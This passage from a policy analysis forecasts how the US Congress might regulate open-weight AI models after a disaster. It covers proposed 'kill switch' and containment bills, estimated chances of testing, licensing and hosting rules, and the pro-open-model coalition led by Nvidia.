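A disaster traced to an open model would change these estimates the most. The response to the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how fast Congress can react. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the act to include rules on containing models.

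Both proposals suited an incident in which the developer still had the model. Neither a shutdown order nor better containment would help against a file on thousands of disks, so after an attack with an open model legislators would have to regulate something else. They would most likely choose publishers, hosting sites and cloud companies, which are easy to find. Officials drafted limits on hosting Chinese models in 2025, so some of the text already exists. If the attack caused many deaths and there was clear evidence of the model's role, the chance of mandatory testing might rise from 50% to 75%, of licensing from 15% to 35%, and of removal duties for hosts from 40% to 70%. The chance of mandatory checks on home computers would probably stay below 5%, because they would take years to install and would miss the machines attackers already have.

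Those numbers depend on the evidence being clear. An attacker who used an open model might also have used a closed one, a search engine and ordinary skill, and each side would stress whichever helped its case. After September 11, Senator Gregg's proposal for encryption controls failed within weeks. One difference now is that legislators already have several bills they could take up after an attack.

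Some members of Congress may also change sides without a disaster. Law360 reports that on the day of the House liability draft, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. As a House member in the 1990s, she had fought the export controls on encryption. She could still believe she was right to do so and think that AI models are a different problem.

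The coalition could also lose Nvidia. Masnick credits the company with putting together the July letter, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is now one of the least popular witnesses in Washington. Hashim and colleagues think subpoenas for Nvidia's board are likely, and expect many more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Under that pressure, Nvidia may stop leading campaigns, or may give up its support for open models in exchange for looser limits on chip sales, which matter more to its income.

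The loss would hurt most in a fight over licensing, where opponents need money and access for a long campaign. Microsoft, Meta and the cloud companies have their own reasons to continue, so the coalition would probably survive under a different leader. It would be in much more trouble if Meta and the other large American publishers stopped releasing weights. The leading open models would then be almost entirely Chinese, and members of Congress who defended them could cite few American developers.
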